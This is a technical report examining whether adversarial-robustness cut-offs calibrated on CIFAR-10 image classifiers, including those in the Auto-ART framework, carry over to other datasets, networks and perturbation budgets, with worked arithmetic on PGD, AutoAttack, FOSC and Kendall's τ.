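# Do adversarial robustness thresholds set on CIFAR-10 hold for other datasets, architectures and perturbation sizes?

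## What is a robustness threshold, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving right answers when someone deliberately alters the pictures by amounts too small to matter to a human viewer. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting the pictures it still classifies correctly. A robustness threshold is a cutoff for making a decision based on this count or on a substitute that is easier to compute. Many thresholds come from experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels in size, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Whether they hold for other pictures, other kinds of network or other sizes of alteration depends a good deal on how they were set.

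### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly, paired with a copy that looks identical to a person but gets a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible change, computed by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as small but deliberately worst-case, which distinguishes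 them from ordinary noise.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to a picture, and a norm is the rule for measuring that change. A computer stores each pixel as three brightness values (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, an attacker may move a red value of 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128, and may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 units at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker moves every value by the full 8 units, that same change has size 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1.

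A budget is therefore meaningless without a norm. An ε of 0.5 is standard in ℓ2 but far too large in ℓ∞. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could recognise it.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. The definition one would really like is stricter. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, count a picture as robust only if the model is right for every possible change within the budget, but nobody can compute this exactly for large networks, and the problem is NP-hard (roughly, no known method avoids an explosion in cost as it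 grows) even for a network with a single layer. An attack settles only half the matter. If it succeeds, the picture is not robust; if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Every robust accuracy that comes from an attack is therefore an upper bound, which later work can lower and never raise. (Certified methods approach from the other side and prove lower bounds, but these often sit far below the truth.)

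### How an attack finds the change

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses a loss, which is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. It also uses the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction to change each value in the picture so that the loss rises fastest. PGD then works as follows.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
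2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in the picture.
3. Move each value by a fixed small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a value has moved further than ε from the original, pull it back to the edge of the budget. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $x$ the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\Pi$ the projection, Mądry and colleagues write one round as

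$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

With a step of 2 and a budget of 8, the red value of 120 from the earlier example rises through 122, 124 and 126 to 128 if its gradient stays positive. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε.

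The same machinery gives the main defence. In adversarial training, PGD alters the training pictures and the network learns from the altered versions, so that training amounts to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, using seven PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale). The network reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

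All three scores are for the same network at the same budget. The network would pass a 55% threshold under the single-step attack and fail it under either version of PGD. So a threshold on robust accuracy is specific to an attack, even when the dataset stays the same.

More steps do not always help, though. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the loss it usually maximizes, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a network computes raw scores (logits) of 3 for the correct class and 1 for a single rival. The probability of the correct class is then about 0.88, and the loss has a gradient that PGD can follow. If all the network's scores are multiplied by 100, its decisions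 stay the same, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist, so the measured robustness is too high.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient values were nearly all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, made PGD effective and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

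### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to address these failures. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. The first, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that still maximizes the cross-entropy loss but adjusts its own step size. The step size starts at 2ε. At scheduled checkpoints, the algorithm halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far.

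APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so the trick in the example above no longer works. AutoAttack runs a targeted variant, which tries to get each picture classified as each of nine chosen wrong classes in turn.

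FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, while PGD searches for the largest loss within a fixed budget. Square Attack uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. It tries random changes to each image, using up to 5,000 queries, and keeps the ones that work.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures the earlier ones failed to break, and a picture counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran them on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten points for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible one.

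RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues set its perturbation budgets at ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar small images but a hundred classes, and at ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, which has much larger images and a thousand classes. They took these budgets from earlier literature, where changes within the budget were meant to leave the true label intact. If another attack lowers a listed model's robust accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, the leaderboard shows the lower figure too.

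They also exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. Such designs often hinder standard attacks without making the classifier more robust. Excluding them keeps the ranking fairly trustworthy, but limits it to models on which AutoAttack tends to work.

The model lists published with *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, include an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with no adversarial training, that has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The best entries at ℓ∞ 8/255 have a robust accuracy of a little over 70%.

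### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold here is a cut-off that someone applies to a test result. Croce and colleagues also call ε a threshold in places, but ε is a condition of the test. The cut-offs come in three kinds.

A pass mark is the robust accuracy a model must reach to be accepted. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses a pass mark of 40% to illustrate its reports.

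A warning limit is a value of some diagnostic beyond which testers should stop believing the robust accuracy they have just measured. RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient-based attacks left, which means more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An attack without gradients ought not to beat attacks that have them, and if it does, the gradients were probably misleading. A flagged model has not failed, but testers should attack it harder. The limit goes back to a single submitted model, on which Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten further points. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random restarts, and robust accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

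The third kind of cut-off is a band on an attack-free score, a number used in place of robust accuracy and computed without attacking the network. One such score is the Robustness Difference Index (RDI), which *RDI* (2025) derives from distances between pictures of the same class and of different classes. The distances are measured in the network's feature space, using the numbers it computes internally for each picture before giving an answer. Each band labels a range of scores; Talluri, for instance, treats values above 0.7 as high robustness. Bands are the most indirect cut-offs because they rely on a relation between score and robustness that was observed on a particular set of models.

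### Three senses of "transfer"

A CIFAR-10 threshold could "hold" on another dataset in three senses. The scores could stay about the same, or models could keep the same robustness ranking. The third possibility is that error rates don't rise, so the threshold lets through no larger a share of what it should stop (false passes) and stops no larger a share of what it should let through (false alarms). These senses are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

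In this invented example, each row is a training recipe used to train one model on dataset A and another on dataset B. The entries are robust accuracies, and the pass mark is 40% on both datasets.

| Recipe | Dataset A | Verdict | Dataset B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62% | pass | 36% | fail |
| Q | 55% | pass | 31% | fail |
| R | 49% | pass | 27% | fail |
| S | 43% | pass | 22% | fail |

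The order is exactly the same in both columns, and every verdict has flipped.

The usual measure of agreement in order is Kendall's τ. Take every possible pair of models and ask whether both datasets put the same one ahead. With C pairs in agreement, D pairs in disagreement and no ties among n models,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Four models make six pairs. All six agree here, so τ = (6 − 0)/6 = 1, the highest possible value. If R and S had changed places on dataset B, five pairs would agree and one would not, and τ would be (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67. A complete reversal would give −1. τ depends only on the order of the scores, not on their sizes or the pass mark, so subtracting another 20 points from every score on B would leave τ at 1. Talluri acknowledges in *Auto-ART* that a high τ between the attack-free score and AutoAttack rankings does not guarantee that the score's absolute values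 are meaningful thresholds for deployment.

Verdicts can also stay the same when the ranking reverses, so a stable ranking is neither sufficient nor necessary for stable verdicts. For example, if four models score 51, 50, 49 and 48% on A and 48, 49, 50 and 51% on B, τ is −1, its lowest possible value. Yet no score has moved by more than three percentage points, and all four models pass a 40% threshold on both datasets.

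Error rates are harder to check because the tester needs independent knowledge of which decisions were right. For a warning limit, the tester can in principle get this by attacking the models much harder and seeing which of the original measurements were inflated. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that on dataset A a limit catches 18 of 20 inflated measurements and wrongly flags 5 of 50 sound ones. Its false-pass rate and false-alarm rate are both 10%. If the same limit catches only 12 of 20 on dataset B and wrongly flags 2 of 50, the rates are 40% and 4%. A tester who relies on the same limit for both datasets therefore misses four times as many inflated measurements on B.

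What counts as an error depends on what the pass mark was for. If 40% is an absolute requirement, because a system's operator can tolerate attackers breaking at most 60% of its pictures, then the four failures on dataset B are correct decisions. The models are too fragile there, and the mark has transferred. But if 40% was meant as shorthand for "somebody trained this model competently", all four failures are false alarms, since the same competent recipes produced both columns. Neither the table nor the 40% figure shows which meaning was intended.

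The table is also plausible. Croce and colleagues list several of the same recipes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one of them has 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. If the recipes keep the same order on both datasets, a cut-off on one has a matching cut-off on the other. A cut-off of 45% on dataset A separates S from the other three recipes, and any cut-off between 22% and 27% on dataset B does the same. But τ provides no information about where that interval lies, so finding it requires measuring models on dataset B.

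## How were the CIFAR-10 thresholds chosen, and how firm are they on CIFAR-10 itself?

The first thing to check is how well a cut-off works on CIFAR-10, because one that works poorly there has little to offer on other datasets. Auto-ART is a convenient case because Talluri published all three kinds of cut-off together in April 2026, with much of the data behind them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and several of its numbers are inconsistent with each other.

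### Where the numbers came from

Auto-ART screens a model with some measurements that need little compute before it runs more compute-heavy attacks. One of them, which Talluri calls FOSC, is the average length of the loss's gradient with respect to the picture. Another, similar to RobustBench's flag, is the gap between white-box attacks, which can use the network's gradients, and black-box attacks, which can use only its outputs. Auto-ART also measures how much slight noise in the picture changes the gradients. It flags a model for gradient masking if at least two of these three signals exceed their limits.

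The screen also computes RDI, the attack-free score. Talluri's version divides the typical distance between a picture and the centre of its class by the typical distance between class centres, then subtracts the result from 1. An RDI of 0.7 therefore means that the spread within classes is 30% of the distance between class centres.

| Cut-off | Value | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient measure (FOSC) | above 0.1 signals masking | chosen to catch at least 92% of 12 configurations known to mask gradients |
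| White-box/black-box gap | above 0.15 signals masking | tuned on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard |
| RDI bands | very low below 0.2, low to 0.4, moderate to 0.7, high above | calibrated on ten RobustBench CIFAR-10 models |
| Pass mark | 40% robust accuracy | none |

Talluri warns that the two masking limits "may require recalibration for different data distributions, model families, or perturbation budgets", and leaves tests on other datasets to future work. Talluri also argues that stable results over five random seeds reduce the problem, but the seeds only change which images are sampled and where the attacks start. The models, dataset and perturbation budget stay the same, so the stable results don't show whether the limits transfer.

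These are the ten models, with their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. The names are leaderboard labels, and a number in brackets is the network's depth in layers.

| Model | FOSC | RDI | Robust accuracy | Flagged for masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang2022 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 71.07% | no |
| Wang2023 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 70.69% | no |
| Rebuffi2021 (70) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 66.56% | no |
| Gowal2021 (70) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 66.10% | no |
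| Gowal2020 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 65.87% | no |
| Rebuffi2021 (28) | 0.06 | 0.63 | 64.58% | no |
| Xu2023 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 63.89% | no |
| Gowal2021 (28) | 0.08 | 0.61 | 63.38% | no |
| Sehwag2021 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 60.27% | yes |
| Wong2020 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 43.21% | yes |

The white-box/black-box gap is missing because Talluri reports no values for it, so readers can't check the limit of 0.15 (15 percentage points) from the paper. RobustBench's limit of 0.2 percentage points is 75 times tighter, although it applies to a slightly different gap.

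Several other checks are still possible with the printed numbers. The arithmetic in them is this report's own, except where the text attributes a figure to a source.

### Does the 0.1 limit detect masking?

Talluri reports that the screen detects masking in 11 of the 12 configurations (92%). The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 62% to 99.8% (the paper prints 64% to 100%). At the lower bound, the screen would miss nearly four in ten masked models.

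Even the interval is too favorable, because it assumes that the limit was fixed before it was tested on new cases. Talluri chose the limit to reach 92% detection on these same 12 configurations, so the rate is weak evidence that the limit would detect the next masked model. The paper gives the number of configurations but does not identify them, so nobody can rerun the test.

It is not even clear that the 92% belongs to the 0.1 limit. Talluri ran an ablation, which means removing parts of the screen to see what each contributes:

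| Signals in use | Masking configurations detected |
|---|---|
| Full screen | 92% |
| Without RDI | 88% |
| Without the white-box/black-box gap | 83% |
| FOSC alone | 75% |
| Without FOSC | 67% |
| RDI alone | 42% |

The gradient measure alone caught 9 of the 12, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%. The paper's definitions list the three signals as FOSC, the attack gap and noise sensitivity, but its ablation uses RDI in place of noise sensitivity.

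Talluri reports that the full screen beats any single signal with p < 0.001, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. The results cannot support this, because both methods ran on the same 12 configurations. If one method catches 11 and the other 9, the lowest possible p-value from an exact paired test is 0.5. For 11 against 5, it is 0.03. The published figure may come from counting five repeat runs on the same configurations as separate evidence.

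A bigger worry is that the limit may not measure masking at all. The two flagged models are also the two least robust of the ten, and the pattern continues among the models that the limit does not flag. Of the 45 pairs of models, 43 have different FOSC values, and in 39 of those the model with the lower FOSC has the higher robust accuracy. Ranking the models by FOSC gives a Kendall τ of 0.78 with AutoAttack, close to RDI's (the ablation gives 0.54, which the printed values do not reproduce). One would expect this of an average gradient length, because the gradient measures how fast the loss rises when the picture changes, and in a robust network the loss tends to rise slowly.

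Talluri treats the low robust accuracy of the two flagged models as consistent with unreliable gradients. But gradient masking makes robustness look too high under weak attacks, and a low score under AutoAttack is not evidence of it. Detecting it requires comparing a weak attack with a strong one on the same network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares accuracy under a single-step attack with accuracy under AutoAttack for a range of networks. Those that mask their gradients are outliers from the general trend, and they are not necessarily the least robust. Talluri's table has only one robust accuracy per model, so it cannot show whether Sehwag2021 or Wong2020 is such an outlier.

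The direction of the rule is also odd, because Auto-ART treats large gradients as suspicious, while a common form of masking makes gradients vanish. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), the single-step attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network succeeded on pictures with an average gradient length of 2.07 and failed on those with an average of 0.03. The failures did not mean that those pictures were safe, since a black-box attack that used gradients from a second network cut accuracy to 13.22%, lower than the white-box attack did.

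Auto-ART would probably flag this network, because the network's average gradient exceeds 0.1 once the attack succeeds on more than about 3% of pictures. The flag would be correct, but the reason for it would be wrong, because the pictures on which the gradients worked would have triggered it.

If a network's gradients are zero everywhere, FOSC is also zero, the best possible value. Noise does not change such gradients, so at most one of the three signals in the paper's definition could fire, and Auto-ART needs two. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a real example, a defence called defensive distillation, whose gradients vanish because its outputs saturate. Its robust accuracy was 95% under the original attack and about 1% under a corrected one. Pintor and colleagues' check for unusable gradients fires when the gradient's length is exactly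 zero, the opposite end of the scale from Auto-ART's limit.

Talluri also reports no test on configurations known to be free of masking, so the false-alarm rate has not been measured directly. If all ten leaderboard models are sound, the two flags among them give a false-alarm rate of 20%, with an exact confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. With a 92% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, screening 1,000 new models of which 100 mask their gradients would flag 92 masked models and 180 sound ones, so only about a third of the warnings would be correct.

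Some models also fall close to the limit. Xu2023 has a FOSC of 0.09 and Sehwag2021 has 0.11, so moving the limit by 0.02 in either direction would change which models are flagged. In the paper's model-by-model ablation, Sehwag2021 loses its flag when FOSC is removed from the screen, and Xu2023 gains one when RDI is removed.

### How much do the RDI bands rest on?

The ranking claim is well supported. Only three of the 45 pairs rank differently by RDI than by robust accuracy: Pang2022 with Wang2023, the two 70-layer models from 2021, and Xu2023 with the 28-layer Gowal2021. This gives τ = (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. Talluri reports 0.82, which would require a fourth discordant pair. Averaging over five runs on different image samples might explain the difference, and both values lie within the paper's interval of 0.71 to 0.93.

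Talluri says that the band edges maximise the Kendall τ between RDI and AutoAttack. But maximising τ can't determine where an edge should go, because moving one from 0.7 to 0.6 leaves the order of the scores, and therefore τ, unchanged.

Perhaps Talluri ranked the models by band label instead. With edges at 0.4 and 0.7, three of the ten models are "high", six "moderate" and one "low". These labels separate 27 of the 45 pairs, 26 of them in the right order, for a τ of (26 − 1)/45, or 0.56. In the misordered pair, the 70-layer Gowal2021 is "high" and the 70-layer Rebuffi2021 is "moderate", although the Rebuffi model has the higher robust accuracy. An upper edge at 0.66 would separate 29 pairs, all in the right order, for a τ of 0.64, so 0.7 is not the best edge on these models under this reading either.

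The lower thresholds are based on almost no data. One model has an RDI between 0.2 and 0.4, and none scores below 0.2. A straight line through all ten points puts an RDI of 0.2 at about 40% robust accuracy. Without Wong2020, the line puts it at about 50%. Both lines fit their own points about equally well (R² of 0.89 and 0.91), so the robust accuracy that counts as "very low robustness" depends on whether one network is included. Talluri promises an analysis of how sensitive the bands are to such choices, but the cross-reference is broken and none of the appendices contains the analysis. The front page of the code repository has no calibration data either.

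### What does the 40% pass mark separate?

The pass mark comes from an example configuration file for a classifier that sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. Talluri doesn't explain how it was chosen, and nothing suggests that anyone tuned it. All ten models in the data pass, and the least robust, Wong2020, clears the mark by 3.2 points.

Whether a model like Wong2020 passes depends on how many images it is tested on. On CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000 images, sampling error is about one percentage point either way, too small to turn Wong2020's pass into a fail. The quick-start example on Talluri's code page uses only 100 images. If the model's true robust accuracy is 43.21%, it would score below 40%, and so fail, on about 23% of random samples of that size.

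The same example file sets the masking flag to "fail", so a model that crosses the warning limit fails. Sehwag2021, which has 60.27% robust accuracy, would fail because its FOSC is 0.11 and the limit is 0.10.

Talluri also uses the 40% mark to illustrate why a test should cover more than one norm. Auto-ART attacks each model with ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial and semantic changes, and takes the lowest robust accuracy as the worst case. Averaged over the ten models, the worst case is 23.5 points below robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and ℓ1 attacks reduce accuracy the most. In the illustration, Wang2023 passes the 40% mark on an ℓ∞ test, while a worst-case test reveals the 23.5-point average drop.

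The worst-case test lowers the result by 23.5 points, from 70.69% to 47.2%, which is still a pass. The illustration labels this result a warning because of the gap between average and worst case.

If every model lost exactly the average 23.5 points, seven of the ten would still pass. The 28-layer Gowal2021 would fail with 39.9% and Xu2023 would pass with 40.4%. Only half a point would separate these two results, and the models' actual drops probably differ from the average by more than that.

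Talluri describes the 23.5-point figure inconsistently. The abstract presents it as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 is the drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to worst-case accuracy. Talluri also lists ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, the largest nearly ten times the usual 8/255, but does not state which budget the accuracies refer to. This matters because a worst case over several norms depends heavily on the budget for each norm.

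### Have other published cut-offs had a better test?

Pintor and colleagues designed six indicators that an attack has gone wrong, two of which need a tuned limit. The "unstable predictions" indicator is triggered when 100 tiny random changes to a picture move the loss by an average of 10% or more of its starting value. The "incomplete optimisation" indicator is triggered when the last ten steps of an attack still contribute 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss, which means the attack probably stopped too early.

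Pintor and colleagues set both limits on nine models, most of them trained on CIFAR-10, and used the same nine in their main experiment. Auto-ART has the same circularity, but these limits could move much further without changing the outcome. On the first indicator, two networks with noisy gradients averaged 0.41 and 1.00, and none of the other seven averaged more than about 0.03. They note that any limit from 0.1 to 0.3 would have given the same result, and they chose the strict end because they consider missing a flawed evaluation worse than questioning a good one. In Auto-ART, the nearest values on either side of the limit are 0.09 and 0.11.

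Pintor and colleagues then applied the indicators to six other robust classifiers, using two of AutoAttack's component attacks. Neither of the indicators with tuned thresholds fired, but another indicator, which has no tuned threshold, fired on all six. It checks whether an attack still fails with an unlimited budget, which should not happen because such an attack can replace the whole image. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, but did not break the models with stronger attacks to confirm it. We therefore don't know which indicators were right, so the six cases can't serve as a test for false alarms or give an error rate.

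In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) avoid much of the problem by testing the attack on a network in which they have planted adversarial examples. They do the following for each test picture.

1. Draw random altered copies of the picture, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Keep the network's layers up to the last, and train a new final layer to tell the inner copies from the edge copies.
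3. Check that it separates them perfectly, and skip the picture if it does not. Every edge copy is now an adversarial example by construction.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues treat anything below 0.95 as insufficient. A purely random attack with about as many tries shows how hard the task was. Every picture has an adversarial example within the budget, so a perfect attack scores 1, and the cut-off only sets how much failure to tolerate. The 0.95 cut-off can therefore be interpreted without a reference set of models, unlike 0.1 on a gradient measure.

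Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences with weak evaluations, all for ℓ∞ attacks, and it caught 11. That is 85%, with an exact interval from about 55% to 98%, which is no more precise than Auto-ART's figure. The evidence behind it is much better, though, because other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two, so the original robustness figures really were inflated. The stronger attacks that broke these defences passed the test, which is some protection against false alarms. However, they adapted the test's design to each defence, so the 13 are not a clean held-out set.

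## Why could the same number mean something different elsewhere?

Zimmermann and colleagues' cut-off of 0.95 means much the same on any dataset, but a gradient limit of 0.1 or a pass mark of 40% does not. The meaning of those two numbers depends on the input units, the perturbation budget, the image size and the number of classes, all of which can differ from the CIFAR-10 setup. Arithmetic can correct for some of these differences, but others come from the data or from how well networks learn from it, and for those no formula gives the new cut-off in advance.

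### How far a small attack can raise the loss

Suppose a picture had only three values, and the loss had gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 with respect to them. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 does best to raise the first value by 0.1, lower the second by 0.1 and raise the third by 0.1. If the loss is close to a straight line over such short distances, it rises by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. For a picture with any number of values, the rise is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm:

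$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1.$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues give the matching rule for other norms in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). For example, an ℓ2 attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty. Whichever method they used, the average gradient norm almost determined the share of images whose predicted label an attack could change.

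The attacks in that experiment moved each value by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is about six times as large, and the loss may curve a lot over that distance. The formula is therefore a better guide to how the damage scales than to its exact size at 8/255.

A limit on the gradient's ℓ1 norm is meaningful only for a given perturbation budget. If a tester is concerned about increases in loss of more than 0.2, the limit is about 6.4 at a budget of 8/255 and 12.75 at 4/255.

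### Two different quantities called FOSC

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced FOSC, the First-Order Stationary Condition, to measure how far an attack is from having finished its job. Let $x^0$ be the original picture, $x^k$ the altered picture after $k$ steps and $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. The angle brackets mean: multiply matching entries and add up the products. Then

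$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x-x^k,\nabla\ell\rangle=\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\nabla\ell\rangle.$$

The first term on the right is the most that any change within the budget could gain, as estimated from the gradient at $x^k$. The second term is what the current change already gains, so the difference is how much more the attack could gain.

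No value has moved by more than ε, so the second term must lie between −ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ and +ε‖∇ℓ‖₁. FOSC therefore lies between 0 and 2ε‖∇ℓ‖₁. The three-value picture shows the whole range, if its gradient stays the same everywhere:

| State of the attack | Changes to the three values | FOSC, ε = 0.1 | FOSC, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved the right way | +ε, −ε, +ε | 0 | 0 |
| Third value moved the wrong way | +ε, −ε, −ε | 0.02 | 0.01 |
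| Nothing moved yet | 0, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Every value moved the wrong way | −ε, +ε, −ε | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Halving the budget halves every entry. In a real network the halving is only approximate, because the gradient changes a little as the perturbation grows.

Wang and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation size of 8/255 and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased, the network's accuracy fell roughly linearly. With the same gradients and a perturbation size of 4/255, those images would have FOSC values from 0 to 0.05, so none would reach a limit of 0.1.

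Talluri's FOSC, the average ℓ2 norm of the gradient, doesn't include ε or depend on how far an attack has progressed. For the three-value picture, it is 0.55 in all eight cases in the table. Halving ε roughly halves the damage an attack can do but leaves Talluri's FOSC unchanged.

The shared name probably also explains why Auto-ART treats large values as suspicious. A large value of the original FOSC means that the attack stopped short, so *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a sign of gradient masking. A large average gradient is not a sign of either. Neither quantity would catch masking caused by vanishing gradients, because both are zero when the gradient vanishes.

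### Units and confidence

Many networks take normalised inputs, which means the software subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation σ. For the data that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, σ was about 0.2. A step of 1 in normalised units is therefore a step of only about 0.2 on the 0–1 pixel scale, so the gradient per normalised unit is about a fifth as large as the gradient per unit on the pixel scale.

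This change doesn't affect the original FOSC as long as the tester also converts the budget, ε. The gradient shrinks by a factor of five and ε grows by the same factor, so their product stays the same. Wang and colleagues list this property, affine invariance, among the reasons for their definition.

The average gradient norm changes with the scale of the inputs, because its formula has no perturbation budget to offset the change. Wong2020 would score 0.028 instead of 0.14 on normalised inputs with σ = 0.2, and would no longer be flagged. On the 0–255 scale it would score about 0.0005. Talluri's budget of 0.031 implies the 0–1 scale, so the limit should be reused only with gradients measured on that scale.

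The scale of the logits is harder to deal with. Take a network with two classes, and let $m$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other one. If all logits are multiplied by $c$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin times a factor of

$$\frac{c}{1+e^{cm}}.$$

| Multiplier c | Factor when the network is right by 2 | Factor when it is wrong by 2 |
|---|---|---|
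| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 1.964 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 5.000 |

The network makes the same decisions on the same pictures in every row. A larger multiplier shrinks the gradient where the network is confidently right and enlarges it where the network is wrong, so the average gradient norm can rise or fall. Suppose the network is right by a margin of 2 on 90% of pictures and wrong by 2 on the rest, and the margin's gradient has length 1. The average gradient norm is then 0.195 with the original logits, which is above Auto-ART's limit of 0.1, and 0.046 with all logits divided by ten, which is below it.

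The original FOSC changes by the same factors. Dividing it by its maximum, 2ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, gives a number from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the budget or the units. In the example where only the third value had moved the wrong way, the result is 0.02/0.16, or 0.125, at either budget. The division also removes the effect of the logit scale when there are two classes, but only part of it when there are more, because rescaling the logits then also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient. The ratio is undefined when the gradient is zero, so a tester would have to count those pictures separately.

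### Larger pictures

RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10. That looks like a weaker attack, but an ImageNet picture cropped to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. If an attacker moves all $d$ values by the full budget, the change has an ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$:

- CIFAR-10: 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74
- ImageNet: 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.09

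So the smaller ℓ∞ budget allows a change 3.5 times as long in ℓ2. In ℓ1, the maximum grows from 96 to about 2,361.

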